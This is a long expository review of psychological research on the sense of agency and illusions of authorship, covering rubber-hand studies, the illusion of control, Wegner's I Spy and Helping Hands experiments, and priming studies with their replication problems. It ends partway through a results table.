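# Illusions of authorship: when people feel they caused what someone or something else did

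## What the sense of agency is and how it is measured

The sense of agency is the feeling or belief that one is causing an action and, through it, its effects. When someone presses a wall switch and the lamp comes on, it seems to her, without any reasoning, that she turned it on. Nezu, Fujino and colleagues (2026) give the same example in *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, along with that of a cursor moving when a hand moves the mouse.

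The sense of agency is right so often that people hardly notice having it. But people sometimes feel that they caused something they did not, or that they did not cause something they did. Both errors are illusions of authorship. Psychologists have deliberately produced them with hand movements, choices, memories and pieces of writing. These illusions have gained some practical interest as people let machines do part of their steering and writing, because a person can feel in control of a system without being in control of it.

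### Agency and ownership

The sense of agency is easy to confuse with the sense of ownership, the feeling that a body, body part or thought is one's own, whether or not one controls it. When a doctor lifts a patient's relaxed arm, the patient feels that the arm is hers but not that she moved it. In ordinary life the two feelings nearly always occur together, and it takes an unusual setup to produce one without the other.

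The best-known setup is the rubber hand illusion. A participant sits with one hand hidden and a life-sized rubber hand in view in front of her, where her own might be. The experimenter strokes both hands with brushes, in time with each other. After a while, most people begin to feel the touch on the rubber hand, which starts to seem like theirs. In the first version, published in 1998, eight of the ten participants used the language of ownership unprompted when describing the experience. If people close their eyes after the stroking and point to their real hand, they tend to point too close to the rubber one, an error called proprioceptive drift. Stroking the two hands out of time mostly removes the illusion.

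Participants in that experiment do nothing, so it can show ownership but little about agency. Kalckert and Ehrsson (2012), in *Moving a rubber hand that feels like your own*, therefore built a version with movement. Participants put their right hand into a box, and a wooden hand in a matching latex glove lay on top. A thin rod joined the participant's index finger to the wooden one, so that when the real finger tapped, the wooden finger tapped too. Participants watched it for three minutes and then rated sixteen statements from −3 (totally disagree) to +3 (totally agree). Some concerned ownership ("I felt as if the rubber hand was my hand"), others agency ("I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw"). Half were decoys, such as the statement that the rubber hand had a will of its own, which should also draw agreement from people who agree with anything that sounds like the point of the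 experiment.

In the main questionnaire experiment, with 32 people, Kalckert and Ehrsson varied two things. Either the participant tapped, or she relaxed her finger while the experimenter worked the rod out of her sight. And the wooden hand either lay as her own would or pointed back to front. The average ratings were these:

| Who moved the fingers, and how the wooden hand lay | Ownership | Agency |
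|---|---|---|
| Participant, natural position | 2.12 | 2.52 |
| Participant, back to front | −0.62 | 2.20 |
| Experimenter, natural position | 1.57 | −0.61 |
| Experimenter, back to front | −0.91 | −1.50 |

People felt that they were moving something that was not theirs when the hand was back to front, and that something of theirs was moving without them when the experimenter moved the rod. Agency and ownership can therefore each occur without the other, though they are not wholly independent, since agency ratings were somewhat higher when the hand lay naturally. The drift measure also supports the distinction. In a separate group, people's pointing shifted 1.73 cm towards the wooden hand after they had moved it in time with their own. The size of this shift correlated with their ownership ratings (0.56, from only 17 people) but not detectably with their agency ratings. *Neural Substrates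 of Body Ownership and Agency during Voluntary Movement*, a later study that crossed all the conditions in one design, also found in its behavioural experiment that the two feelings could occur separately.

Only the ownership in this set-up is an illusion. Participants who tapped did move the wooden finger, through the rod, and those who relaxed did not, so the agency ratings in the table are about right. Participants came nearest to an error in another condition, where the experimenter disconnected the rod and moved the wooden finger by hand, about half a second behind the participant's. The average agency rating fell from 2.44 to 0.66. That is still on the "agree" side of zero, but Kalckert and Ehrsson say that a group felt agency only if its average is at least +1, so by their rule the delay eliminated it.

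### Feeling and judgement

Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, divide the sense of agency into a feeling of agency and a judgement of agency. The feeling is an automatic, non-conceptual registration of whether one is the agent of what is happening. The judgement is a belief about who did it, based on the feeling and on whatever else the person knows, such as who was in the room, which events usually follow which, and what other people would expect.

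People can judge that they caused something without feeling that they did. Suppose a woman presses a switch and the radio comes on. She expected something quite different, and it does not feel like her doing. But she is alone in the house and has just touched a switch, so she concludes that she must have caused it. In *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, Moore (2016) uses a similar case of a person alone in a room to show how beliefs can overrule the feeling of agency.

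Cricket behaviour is one reason to think that there is a low-level process and not just quick reasoning. Synofzik and colleagues point out that crickets can tell the sounds they make from sounds that come from elsewhere, though they presumably hold no beliefs about authorship. This supports an automatic sorting of events into self-made and not, but it does not show that the sorting feels like anything, in crickets or in people. So when a researcher asks people in an experiment whether they caused something, their answer is a judgement that may or may not have a feeling behind it.

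### Illusions in two directions

Crossing what people cause with what they feel they cause gives four cases, two of them accurate.

| | Felt as one's own doing | Not felt as one's own doing |
|---|---|---|
| Caused it | Pressing a working switch and seeing the lamp light | Knocking the plug loose with a foot and blaming the bulb |
| Did not cause it | Pressing a dead crossing button and crediting it when the lights change | Seeing a neighbour's lamp come on |

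Moore cites a survey of pedestrian crossings in New York that found most of the buttons did nothing because timers controlled the lights. Many office thermostats apparently do nothing either. He also describes what the sociologist James Henslin observed during some weeks in the 1960s among St. Louis cab drivers who played craps, a dice game. The drivers threw hard when they needed a high number and gently when they needed a low one. This suggests they felt they had some influence over the dice, though a gambler may keep up a ritual without quite believing in it.

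Disowning an act is rarer in daily life, or at least harder to notice, because a person who does it does not look to herself as the cause. The clearest examples are clinical. Some people with schizophrenia have passivity symptoms, in which their own actions seem to be outside their control. Moore quotes one patient as saying, "my fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them." The patient still calls them "my fingers", so the sense of ownership remains even though the sense of agency is lost. In anarchic hand syndrome, which often follows damage to a brain region involved in planning movement, a hand reaches for objects and handles them competently, but the person does not experience the movements as her own actions. *A Cognitive Account of Agentive Awareness* treats the syndrome as evidence that controlling a movement and being aware of it as one's own action are separable.

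These cases raise the question of what "caused it" means. The movement comes from the patient's own nervous system, but it may not follow from any intention of hers, and one could reasonably say that her hand did it and she did not. An experiment that Moore describes provides a clearer example in healthy people. Participants in gloves tapped a finger out of their own sight and watched the tapping on a screen with a short delay. The experimenters told them that the hand on the screen might be their own or an experimenter's, and that it could switch at any moment. It was always their own, but participants' answers switched back and forth between "mine" and "the experimenter's", so for part of the time they were disowning movements that they were making deliberately.

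### How much control a person really has

Calling something an illusion requires a standard of what was true. For an outcome that can happen many times, the usual standard is contingency: the chance of the outcome if one acts, minus its chance if one does not. In symbols,

ΔP = P(outcome | act) − P(outcome | no act)

If a lamp lights whenever someone presses the switch and never otherwise, the probability of light is 1 with a press and 0 without one. The difference is 1 − 0 = 1, which means complete control. A difference of zero means that acting has no effect on how likely the outcome is. A negative difference means that acting tends to prevent the outcome, which is also a kind of control.

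In an invented example, a woman sits by a lamp with a button beside it. She has 40 turns, and she presses the button on 20 of them and does nothing on the other 20. The lamp lights on 15 of the 20 turns when she presses (75%) and on 15 of the 20 when she doesn't (also 75%). Her control, or contingency, is the difference between these rates, 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. But the button will seem to her to work, because the lamp lights after three presses in four. The only evidence that it is useless comes from the turns when she didn't press it, and those are easy to ignore. If she pressed on every turn, she would have no such evidence, which is roughly the situation of a pedestrian who always presses the crossing button. If the lamp had lit on only 5 of the idle turns, the contingency would have been 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and she would have had real but partial control.

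Contingency is an imperfect measure of causation. If the woman pressed the button only when she heard a click that always came just before the light, her presses would coincide with the light even if the button did nothing. A fair test therefore needs presses that do not depend on such signals. ΔP also cannot show who caused a single event, such as one movement of an arm. In those cases, experimenters know who moved the arm because they told that person to move it.

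Research on the illusion of control, the belief that one influences outcomes that are really a matter of chance, took shape in the 1970s. In one experiment in Ellen Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975), people who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted considerably more money for it than people who had been given one, though every ticket had the same chance of winning. The selling price is an indirect measure, since some of the difference might reflect attachment to a ticket one has chosen. Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, in *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students* (1979), asked about control directly. Students chose on each trial whether to press a button, saw whether a light came on, and afterwards estimated how much control they had had. The experimenters had set in advance how likely the light was to come on with and without a press. Students who were not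 depressed claimed control they lacked when the light came on often or when they wanted it to come on. When they did have control but the outcome was unwelcome, they underestimated their control. Their errors followed what they would have liked to be responsible for. Depressed students judged their control more accurately, but later researchers have had trouble replicating this difference.

### Asking people, and not asking them

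Measuring what people feel is harder than measuring what they control. Moore notes that the experience of agency is "thin". Someone reaching for a cup, for example, is aware of the cup's colour but barely aware of feeling in charge of the reach. Researchers have two ways around this problem.

An explicit measure is a rating or a yes-no answer about whether one caused something. Examples are the wooden-hand questionnaire and the choice between "mine" and "the experimenter's" on the glove video. In another common form, participants press a key, something happens after a varying delay, and they rate how far their press caused it. Shorter delays usually bring higher ratings. The advantage of explicit measures is that they directly record what people are prepared to say about their own authorship, which is what counts in many settings, such as a court or a workplace. But they cannot separate a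 feeling of control from a sensible inference about how the apparatus probably works.

Ratings of control are also open to demand characteristics, the cues from which participants can guess what result an experiment is expected to produce. After an elaborate procedure, a participant asked "How much control did you feel?" may guess that the expected answer is not "none" and give a higher rating.

With implicit measures, researchers don't ask people whether they felt in control, so participants are less able to guess what is expected of them. One such measure is intentional binding, the finding that people judge a voluntary act and its effect to be closer together in time than they were. Another is sensory attenuation, the finding that a touch feels weaker when people produce it themselves, which would explain why they cannot tickle themselves. But participants are only judging time or intensity,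 so researchers need separate evidence that these judgements reflect a feeling of having caused the effect.

That evidence is patchy. Grünbaum and Christensen (2020), in *Measures of agency*, collect studies in which binding and attenuation did not correlate with each other, and in which implicit measures did not correlate with explicit ones. If all these measures captured one underlying sense, people who scored high on one should tend to score high on the others. Nezu and colleagues see no contradiction, because they think implicit measures tend to capture the feeling of agency and explicit ones the judgement of agency. That may be right, but it does not explain why binding and attenuation, which are both implicit measures, would fail to correlate.

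Grünbaum and Christensen go further, arguing that "sense of agency" is a name for several things. It may mean the ability to tell one's own actions from other people's, which an experimenter can score as correct or incorrect, or what acting feels like, which can be known only from the person's report. It may also concern one's body or the world beyond it. The pedestrian who presses a disconnected crossing button is right that she moved her finger and wrong that she changed the lights, and a single question about whether she felt in control would not separate the two beliefs.

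## The I Spy experiment: claiming a stop that a partner made

The psychologist Daniel Wegner thought that people infer what they have caused, much as they infer what a billiard ball has caused. They see one ball roll up to another and the second roll away, and they conclude that the first moved the second, though they never see the causation itself. *Apparent Mental Causation* (Wegner and Wheatley, 1999) applied this idea, which came from David Hume, to people's own actions. Someone thinks about doing something, notices herself doing it, and infers that the thought caused the action. According to their theory, this inference gives her the feeling of having willed it.

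Wegner and Wheatley give the example of a woman looking at a tree in a park on a windless day. She gets the idea that one of its branches is about to move, and it moves. She looks away, looks back, has the same idea, and the branch moves again. She would probably start to feel that she was moving it. Wegner and Wheatley think that people are in the same position with their own arms and legs, because they get an idea of what a limb will do, the limb does it, and they feel that they caused it.

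### Priority, consistency and exclusivity

The woman would not feel responsible if the branch moved before she thought of it, if something else moved instead, or if she saw a lumberjack shaking the tree. Wegner and Wheatley derive three conditions for the feeling of will from these cases.

Priority means that the thought comes before the act, but not too long before. Wegner and Wheatley could only guess at the limit. People looking at an ambiguous drawing, such as a wire cube that can seem to face either of two ways, tend to switch between the two views about every three seconds, so a thought might stay linked to an act for about that long. If the link depends on short-term memory, the limit could be nearer thirty seconds. Either way, a woman who thinks of emptying a bowl of soup over her boss's head, forgets the idea, and does it at a dinner some days later should not feel that she willed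 it. Someone who absently drives to work on a day off should not feel that they willed the trip either.

Consistency means that the thought matches the act. Wegner and Wheatley use this condition to explain why people who hold a weight on a chain often feel that it swings by itself. The weight tends to swing as they expect, but it moves in the opposite direction to the hand, so they can't find an earlier thought that fits what they see. Wegner and Wheatley explain dowsing rods, which seem to dip towards water by themselves, in a similar way.

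Exclusivity means that the person sees no other possible cause. People who pressed answer keys with a partner's fingers resting on their own gave the partner part of the credit for the answers, though the partner had not heard the questions. Wegner and Wheatley suggest that hypnosis also weakens exclusivity, because after following a long series of easy instructions, people come to see the hypnotist's words as the cause of their actions and their own thoughts as merely repeating those words.

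None of the conditions requires the thought to have caused the act. A falling barometer reliably comes before a storm without causing it, because low air pressure causes both. Wegner and Wheatley say that unconscious processes in the brain might likewise produce both the thought and the act, whether or not the two are connected. If so, an experimenter should be able to make people feel they willed something they didn't do, by prompting the right thought just before it happens.

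### The shared board

Wegner and Wheatley needed a movement that someone else made but that participants could believe was theirs. They took their idea from the Ouija board, where several people rest their fingers on one pointer and nobody is sure who is moving it.

The participants were 51 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. Each arrived at about the same time as a confederate, who worked for the experimenter but posed as another student. The two sat across a small table from each other and put their fingertips on a 12-centimetre square board mounted on a computer mouse. They moved the board together in slow circles, which moved a cursor around a screen that both could see. The screen showed a photograph from the children's book *I Spy* with about fifty small toys, including a swan, a dinosaur and a car.

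The experimenter told the pair that the study was about how feelings of intention come and go. They were to stop the cursor about every thirty seconds, and after each stop, each person was to rate it privately by marking a line on a clipboard. One end of the line was labeled "I allowed the stop to happen" and the other "I intended to make the stop". Wegner and Wheatley converted the marks to scores from 0 (allowed) to 100 (intended).

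The participant and the confederate both wore headphones. On each trial the participant moved the board for thirty seconds and then heard ten seconds of music, which signaled the pair to stop after waiting a few seconds, as the experimenter had instructed. The participant also heard a single word, which the experimenter described as a mild distraction. The experimenter said that the two would hear different words, and demonstrated this by playing a few seconds of the tape and asking each what they had heard. The confederate always named a different word from the participant's.

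In fact the confederate heard no words or music, only instructions. On four trials, called forced stops, the confederate was told to steer to a particular toy, such as the swan, and stop on it at the end of a countdown, about halfway through the participant's music. The participant heard the toy's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it, with a different toy each time. The word always matched the toy, and it was always unclear which person had made the stop. Only the timing of the thought changed, so this was a test of priority. The four forced stops were scattered among 23 other trials (32 for later participants) on which the confederate let the participant stop wherever she liked.

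These free stops also tested whether hearing a toy's name made people steer towards it. If it did, they might have helped to make the forced stops, and would have been right to claim some of the credit. On the free stops, the cursor stopped an average of 7.60 centimetres from a toy when participants had just heard its name, and 7.83 centimetres away when they had heard the name of something that was not in the picture. The difference could easily have arisen by chance.

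### What the ratings were

Participants gave the forced stops an average rating of 52 and the free stops an average of 56. Their ratings of the forced stops depended on when they heard the word. Wegner and Wheatley show the four averages in a graph but don't print the figures, and later writers have read the graph slightly differently. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (Shepherd, 2015) gives 44 for a word heard 30 seconds before the stop and 60 for one heard 5 seconds before. *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis* (Reimer, 2020) gives up to 65 for a word heard 1 second before. When the word came 1 second after the stop, ratings were low again.

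Wegner and Wheatley tested whether the four averages rose and then fell, which statisticians call a quadratic effect. They found this effect, with F(1, 47) = 5.00. If timing made no difference, a curve at least this marked would appear about 3% of the time. That is below psychologists' conventional 5% threshold, but not far below it.

The result also comes from incomplete data. The confederate sometimes could not force the stop because the cursor was too far from the toy or already sliding past it. Wegner and Wheatley dropped those trials, along with stops where another toy was closer to the cursor. That left 27 to 40 valid responses from the 51 people at each of the four timings, and only eight people had valid responses at all four. To handle the gaps, they used a statistical method that assumes the data were missing at random, meaning roughly that whether a rating was missing had nothing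 to do with what it would have been.

That assumption is open to doubt. A confederate would find it hardest to force a stop on the swan when the participant was pushing somewhere else, and that participant would presumably have felt least responsible for the stop. If so, the remaining trials are disproportionately ones where the participant was going along with the movement, which could have raised the ratings generally. This selection would explain the difference between timings only if people resisted less when they had just heard the toy's name. That is possible, since many of them said in interviews afterwards that they had looked for the things they heard named.

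### Two ways of reading a 60

Wegner and Wheatley concluded that participants who heard the word 1 or 5 seconds before the stop reported having made it intentionally. Several philosophers have replied that a rating of about 60 does not show this. Nahmias (2005), in *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, points out that the ratings rose only from about 45 to about 60, on a scale where 100 stands for an intended stop. Mylopoulos (2015), in *Conscious intention*, argues that people who rated the forced stops just over halfway up the scale were unsure who had made them, as anyone would be when two people have their fingers on the same board. Reimer quotes the philosopher Sven Walter, who similarly argues that a stop that felt fully intended should be rated 100, but even the stops that people were free to make were rated only 56.

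The objection is right that participants did not claim the forced stops outright. The experiment shows a shift in how credit seemed to divide between two people. But the comparison with the free stops also supports Wegner and Wheatley. The confederate let the participant decide on free stops and made the decision on forced stops, yet average ratings differed by only 4 points, while the timing of a word changed ratings by about 16. So participants' sense of whose stop it was depended less on who decided it than on whether they had heard the word a few seconds earlier.

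Reimer explains the middling ratings differently. When asked how much they had intended a stop, he argues, participants could easily have understood the question as asking how much their hand's push had contributed, and did not take it to be about their thoughts. Both people moved the board throughout, each responding to the other, so every stop was to some extent a joint action, and neither could tell exactly how much of it was theirs. On this account, any mistake participants made was about how much their hands had done. Reimer cites the similar ratings for free and forced stops as evidence for his reading.

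Wegner's own example of a mistake about agency, which Reimer discusses, has the same structure. Wegner once worked the joystick of a game machine in a toy shop while a little monkey jumped over barrels, then realised that he was watching a demonstration and not playing. He did move the joystick, but he was mistaken about what it did, like a pedestrian who thinks a dead crossing button changed the lights.

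The check on free stops suggests that hearing "swan" did not make people move towards the swan, which counts against part of Reimer's account. It does not show that they weren't pushing on the forced trials. But joint pushing went on whatever the timing of the word, so it cannot by itself explain why ratings rose when the word came shortly before the stop. On Reimer's reading, the word must have led people to overestimate their own push, which would still be an illusion of authorship, though a more modest one than Wegner and Wheatley had in mind.

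A participant could also have reached a rating of 60 by sensible reasoning from false information. Suppose she begins by thinking it equally likely that she or her partner steered to the swan. There are about fifty toys, so a partner with no special interest in the swan would stop on it about 2% of the time. She has just heard the word "swan", and supposes that this made her slightly more likely to go there, say 3%. The chance that the stop was hers is then

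0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.02) = 0.6

The 3% is invented, and nobody does this calculation in her head. But a participant could notice that she had heard "swan", recall that her partner was hearing different words, and decide that the stop was probably more her doing than the partner's. A word from half a minute earlier would count for less, since by then she might have forgotten it or given up looking. Her conclusion is wrong because the experimenter misled her about what was in the partner's headphones. This explanation is close to Wegner and Wheatley's theory that people infer authorship from such signs, but they also think the inference produces an experience of will. We cannot tell from a mark on a line whether the participant had that experience or just made a reasonable guess.

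### Whether conscious will is an illusion

Wegner concluded from I Spy and related findings that the feeling of consciously willing one's actions is an illusion in general, not only in odd set-ups with a shared board. He and Wheatley compare it to a magic trick in which the audience sees a rabbit come out of a seemingly empty hat but doesn't see the magician put it there earlier. Similarly, people are aware of their thought and then their act, but not of the brain processes that produced both.

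People's feeling of having willed an action does not always match whether they made it. They deny making the movements of pendulums and dowsing rods that they are making themselves, and in I Spy they partly claim a stop that a partner made. Wegner and Wheatley also cite an experiment in which magnetic pulses to the motor area of the brain influenced which index finger people moved, especially when they moved quickly. Participants still thought they were choosing freely, although Wegner and Wheatley concede that the report gives little detail on how the researchers established this. They also cite the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet, who asked people to move a finger whenever they felt like it and to note on a clock when they first became aware of intending to. A slow change in the brain's electrical activity began at least 550 milliseconds before the movement, and people became aware of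 their intention 350 to 400 milliseconds after that change began.

These findings make it hard to believe that people directly perceive their thoughts causing their actions. If they did, a word in the headphones should not affect how responsible they feel for a partner's stop. The findings give reasonable support to Wegner and Wheatley's narrower claim that the feeling of will comes from a process that interprets actions, not from the process that produces them.

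The I Spy experiment does not show that the feeling of willing an action is generally wrong. Wegner and Wheatley say that the apparent and real causes of actions probably correspond some of the time. But in his 2002 book, *The Illusion of Conscious Will*, Wegner wrote that people's sense of being conscious agents is "technically wrong all the time". Nahmias responds that an experience is illusory if it presents something as having a feature it lacks. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of the same length look unequal because their arrowheads are angled differently. So someone who calls the feeling of will an illusion has to say which feature it presents actions as having, and then show that actions lack it.

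Nahmias considers several accounts of what acting feels like. If it felt like being a soul that moves the body from outside the physical world, the feeling would probably be wrong, but Nahmias doubts that it feels like that, and psychological experiments would not be the way to refute it. If it felt like knowing infallibly why one acts, the feeling would also be wrong, but people readily accept that they sometimes misunderstand their own motives. Nahmias does think people feel that their intentions cause their actions. To show that this feeling is an illusion, Wegner would need evidence that intentions do not cause actions, and I Spy provides none. The confederate made the forced stops, so the experiment tests how people judge somebody else's movement, not whether a person who decides to raise her arm raises it because she decided to.

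Libet's finding bears more directly on that question, but it is disputed. Shepherd describes later work by the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and colleagues, who suggest that the early electrical change is random background activity that drifts upwards before a spontaneous movement. On their account, the brain decides later, at about the time when people say they became aware of the decision. In another study, an experienced meditator noticed the urge to move and then held off for up to three seconds, so the electrical change did not commit the meditator to moving at once. Shepherd argues more broadly that a feeling can be open to manipulation and still be accurate most of the time. Vision, for example, is usually accurate even though experimenters can fool it in many ways.

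Nahmias also doubts that priority, consistency and exclusivity are enough for the ordinary feeling of agency. He cites Christina, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who lost the sense of where her body was and learned to move again by watching herself. Her intentions came before her movements and matched them, and the movements had no other apparent cause, but she did not recover her normal sense of herself. This is some evidence that bodily feedback matters too, though Christina described herself as disembodied, which sounds more like a loss of ownership than of agency. The three conditions may not be necessary either. A pianist playing a well-practised piece has no separate thought before each note but still feels that she is the one playing.

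Nahmias makes an exception for mental actions such as calculating, planning and deciding. These involve no feedback from muscles and joints, so the three conditions are more likely to be sufficient for them. If he is right, Wegner's theory may better describe how people claim choices and ideas than how they claim movements, although Wegner and Wheatley tested it on a movement.

### The Wheel of Fortune task

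The interviews after I Spy raised the possibility that participants who heard "swan" and went looking for the swan may have wanted to stop there. Their higher ratings might then reflect this goal rather than the thought alone, and the experiment's design could not settle which. Aarts, Custers and Wegner (2005), in *On the inference of personal authorship*, built a task to separate the two explanations. It relied mainly on priming, which means presenting something to bring an idea to mind before a person acts or judges. In some conditions the prime was subliminal, too brief for people to see consciously, so they could not decide to aim for it.

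The task resembles a wheel of fortune. Eight white tiles form a rectangular path on a computer screen. The participant holds down a key to move a grey square rapidly round the path, while the computer moves another grey square at the same speed in the opposite direction. When the word "stop" appears, the squares are invisible, and the participant presses a second key as fast as possible. Then one tile turns black. The experimenters have told the participant that this tile marks where either her square or the computer's was when she pressed. She rates how much she caused the square to land there, from 1 ("not at all me") to 10 ("absolutely me").

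In the first experiment, 53 students did eight rounds without a prime, then eight more in one of two conditions. In one condition, the tile that was about to turn black lit up for 34 milliseconds just before the participant had to press, which served as a subliminal prime. In the other, participants were given the explicit goal of stopping the square on that tile. The black square appeared on each of the eight tiles once in every set of eight rounds, so where it landed did not depend on when anyone pressed. Any rating above 1 therefore overstated the participant's influence.

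Aarts and colleagues found that priming the position made people feel more responsible for the stop, whether or not they could consciously see the prime. Using unseen primes improves on I Spy because people can't guess the purpose of a prime they haven't seen, so demand characteristics are less of a worry. In the first experiment, however, the unprimed rounds always came first, so people's ratings could have risen because they were getting used to the task. The third experiment tested whether the prime worked by giving people the goal of stopping at the primed position, and Aarts and colleagues concluded that it did not.

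Aarts, Wegner and Dijksterhuis (2006), in *On the feeling of doing*, again found that priming an outcome raised felt authorship, in a study that included people with low mood. Jones, de-Wit and colleagues (2008) attempted to replicate the task in *A new spin on the Wheel of Fortune*. Theirs is a more useful test because none of the four researchers had worked on the original. Priming increased the experience of agency overall, but when they analysed men and women separately, they found the effect only in women. The theory of apparent mental causation does not predict this difference. It may be real, or it may be due to chance, since the overall effect was modest. People who reported more experiences resembling the passivity symptoms of schizophrenia were no more or less susceptible to the primes.

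Primes that people can see do not always increase the feeling of agency. In *You should read this!* (2014), participants chose freely between two buttons after a prime that matched one of them. They felt less agency when they pressed the button that did not match a subliminal prime, but with a visible prime they felt less agency when they pressed the button that did match. One explanation that fits Wegner's theory is that a visible prime is a rival cause, so people who see an instruction and then follow it may feel that they were merely obeying. The words in I Spy were audible and still raised the ratings, perhaps because the experimenter had passed them off as a distraction.

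### Priming the author instead of the act

Dijksterhuis, Preston and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of Subliminal Priming of Self and God on Self-Attribution of Authorship*, primed an agent instead of an outcome. Participants raced a computer to remove strings of letters from the screen. Before each string, a prime flashed between two rows of X's for about 15 to 17 milliseconds. Participants then pressed a key to say whether the string was a word, which removed it unless the computer had removed it first. After each trial, they rated on a six-point scale whether they or the computer had removed it. In the table, higher ratings mean participants took more credit.

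| Prime | Participants | Rating after the prime | Rating after a neutral prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" or "me" (in Dutch) | 15 | 3.83 | 3.64 |
| "Computer" | 30 | 3.87 | 4.05 |
| "God", among believers | 20 | 3.05 | 3.63 |
| "God", among non-believers | 35 | 4.01 | 3.72 |

The primes did not change how quickly people responded or how often they beat the computer, so Dijksterhuis and colleagues conclude that only the feeling of authorship changed. They think people keep a likely author in mind, usually themselves, and take less credit when reminded of another plausible author. God is a plausible author only to someone who believes in God, and the small rise among non-believers could have been due to chance. People also underestimated their own part whatever the prime. In the experiments with "I" and "God", they removed about four in five strings themselves but gave ratings near the middle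 of the scale.

The first two differences are about a fifth of a point, and the samples are small. This matters because psychologists have had great trouble reproducing priming effects. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) collected 70 attempts to repeat, as closely as possible, experiments in which a subtle prime had changed people's thoughts, attitudes or behaviour. One such experiment found that people walked more slowly after reading words related to old age. Twelve of the 18 attempts that included one of the original researchers succeeded, but none of the 52 by independent teams did. The average effect in the independent attempts was 0.002 standard deviations, practically zero, although replications had far more participants than the originals.

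The review by Mac Giolla and colleagues gives reason for caution about the agency experiments but does not settle whether their findings hold, because it left out studies in which the same people go through both the primed and unprimed conditions. I Spy, the Wheel of Fortune task and the race against the computer all use this design, which compares each person with themselves and can detect smaller differences. Making someone think of a tile's position is also simpler than making them walk slowly. At least one independent team has replicated the Wheel of Fortune effect, so it is better supported than the God effect, which depends on 20 believers and a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The replication by Jones and colleagues does not make up for the lost trials in I Spy, a different task that used audible words.

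In *Everyday Magical Powers*, Pronin, Wegner and colleagues (2006) used no subliminal primes. They invited 36 people, one at a time, to play witch doctor in a supposed study of voodoo and physical health. The victim was a confederate, who behaved neutrally with half of the participants. With the others he arrived late, was rude to the experimenter, chewed gum with his mouth open and wore a T-shirt that said "Stupid people shouldn't breed". Each participant spent a minute alone thinking about him, then stuck pins into a doll with his name on it while he sat across the table. He then said he had a slight headache. Participants who had met the obnoxious version, and so presumably had harmful thoughts to match the headache, were more likely to believe that they had caused it.

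Demand characteristics could easily have affected participants' answers. Before bringing out the pins, the experimenter gave everyone a scientific article on how a curse could make a frightened person ill, to make the curse believable. Participants who later admitted some responsibility may have been agreeing with the article. But both groups read it, so the article does not explain the difference between them.

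In a second study, spectators watching someone shoot a basketball were more inclined to think they had helped him succeed if they had first pictured him succeeding. Observers who knew what a spectator had pictured also gave that spectator credit for the shots, even though they had no access to the spectator's inner experience and knew only that a fitting thought had come before the event. The same information was apparently enough for the spectators, which suggests that their claims, too, were largely judgements about cause.

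## Helping hands: feeling control over another person's arms

In I Spy, the participant had her fingers on the board, so she could reasonably think she might have made the stop. Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman (2004), in *Vicarious Agency*, instead asked people how much control they felt over arms that plainly belonged to someone else. Psychologists use the term vicarious agency for a feeling of control over movements made by another person or by a machine.

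### The arms in the mirror

The set-up comes from a pantomime sometimes called helping hands, in which one person stands behind another and supplies the arms. Wegner and his colleagues recruited 33 pairs of University of Virginia students who did not know each other, and randomly chose one student in each pair as the participant. She put on gloves, headphones and a smock with a cardboard back that rose above her head. She faced a full-length mirror with her arms at her sides, under the smock. The other student, the hand helper, stood directly behind her in similar gloves and reached forward through sleeves attached to the smock's shoulders. The participant saw two gloved arms where her own would normally be, whether she looked down or into the mirror.

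Over three and a half minutes, the helper heard and carried out 26 instructions, such as to wave hello with the right hand or make the OK sign with both. Sixteen participants heard the same instructions through their own headphones, and 17 heard nothing. Like the word "swan" in I Spy, the instructions gave the participants who heard them a thought that came before the movement and matched it, although the helper was still an obvious rival cause.

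Participants then answered questions on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Felt control was the average of two ratings: how much control they had felt over the arms' movements, and how much they had felt they were consciously willing the arms to move. Those who heard the instructions averaged 3.00, and those who heard nothing averaged 2.05. Those who heard the instructions also gave higher ratings for how much the arms felt like their own (3.25 versus 2.76), but that gap could easily be chance in a sample this small.

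One of the printed figures for felt control is probably a copying error. Wegner and colleagues report that chance would produce a difference this large less than 2% of the time. But with the standard deviation they give for the group that heard nothing, 1.61, the difference would fall just short of the usual 5% threshold. The same 1.61 appears for that group's answers to another question, where it does fit the reported test. The two later experiments were much larger in any case.

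### Wrong instructions and a snapped rubber band

The second experiment, with 137 Harvard students, added a group who heard the wrong instructions. Their tape gave the helper's instructions in a different order, plus four that the helper never carried out. An experimenter now played the helper. Felt control averaged 2.46 with matching instructions, 1.74 with none and 1.77 with wrong ones, so instructions raised the ratings only when they matched the helper's movements. Wrong instructions also made people find the arms more annoying.

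Wegner and his co-authors also took a measure that did not rely on what people said. Just before and just after the series of movements, the helper snapped a rubber band against his or her own wrist. Electrodes on the participant's fingers recorded skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes people sweat slightly. All three groups reacted about equally to the first snap, averaging 0.040 on the researchers' index. At the second snap, people who had heard matching instructions reacted as strongly as before (0.043), but the reaction fell to 0.018 in the group with no instructions and 0.002 in the group with wrong ones. The researchers suggest that these two groups had got used to the snap, and that the group with matching instructions had not because they had come to feel some empathy with the arms.

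That may be so, but the skin response is weak evidence about control. Across participants, it barely correlated with felt control (0.05) and correlated slightly more (0.25) with how well people thought they could anticipate the movements. Attention would explain this at least as well as empathy does. Someone who hears what a pair of hands is about to do has a reason to keep watching them, and is more likely to react when one of them gets hurt.

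### Early, late, and with movements of one's own

The third experiment, with 123 Harvard students, varied when participants heard the instructions. One group heard each instruction three seconds before the helper did, and another heard it three seconds after, when the movement was usually over.

Some participants in the earlier experiments had made small movements under the smock in response to the instructions, so their own muscles might have produced the feeling of control. The experimenters therefore asked one group to copy each movement slightly with their hidden hands, and another to tap their legs whenever they heard an instruction.

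| What participants heard and did | People | Felt control (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions early | 22 | 2.55 |
| Instructions at the same time as the helper | 21 | 2.02 |
| Instructions late | 21 | 1.71 |
| No instructions | 21 | 1.82 |
| Same time, copying the movements | 18 | 2.87 |
| Same time, tapping their legs | 20 | 2.32 |

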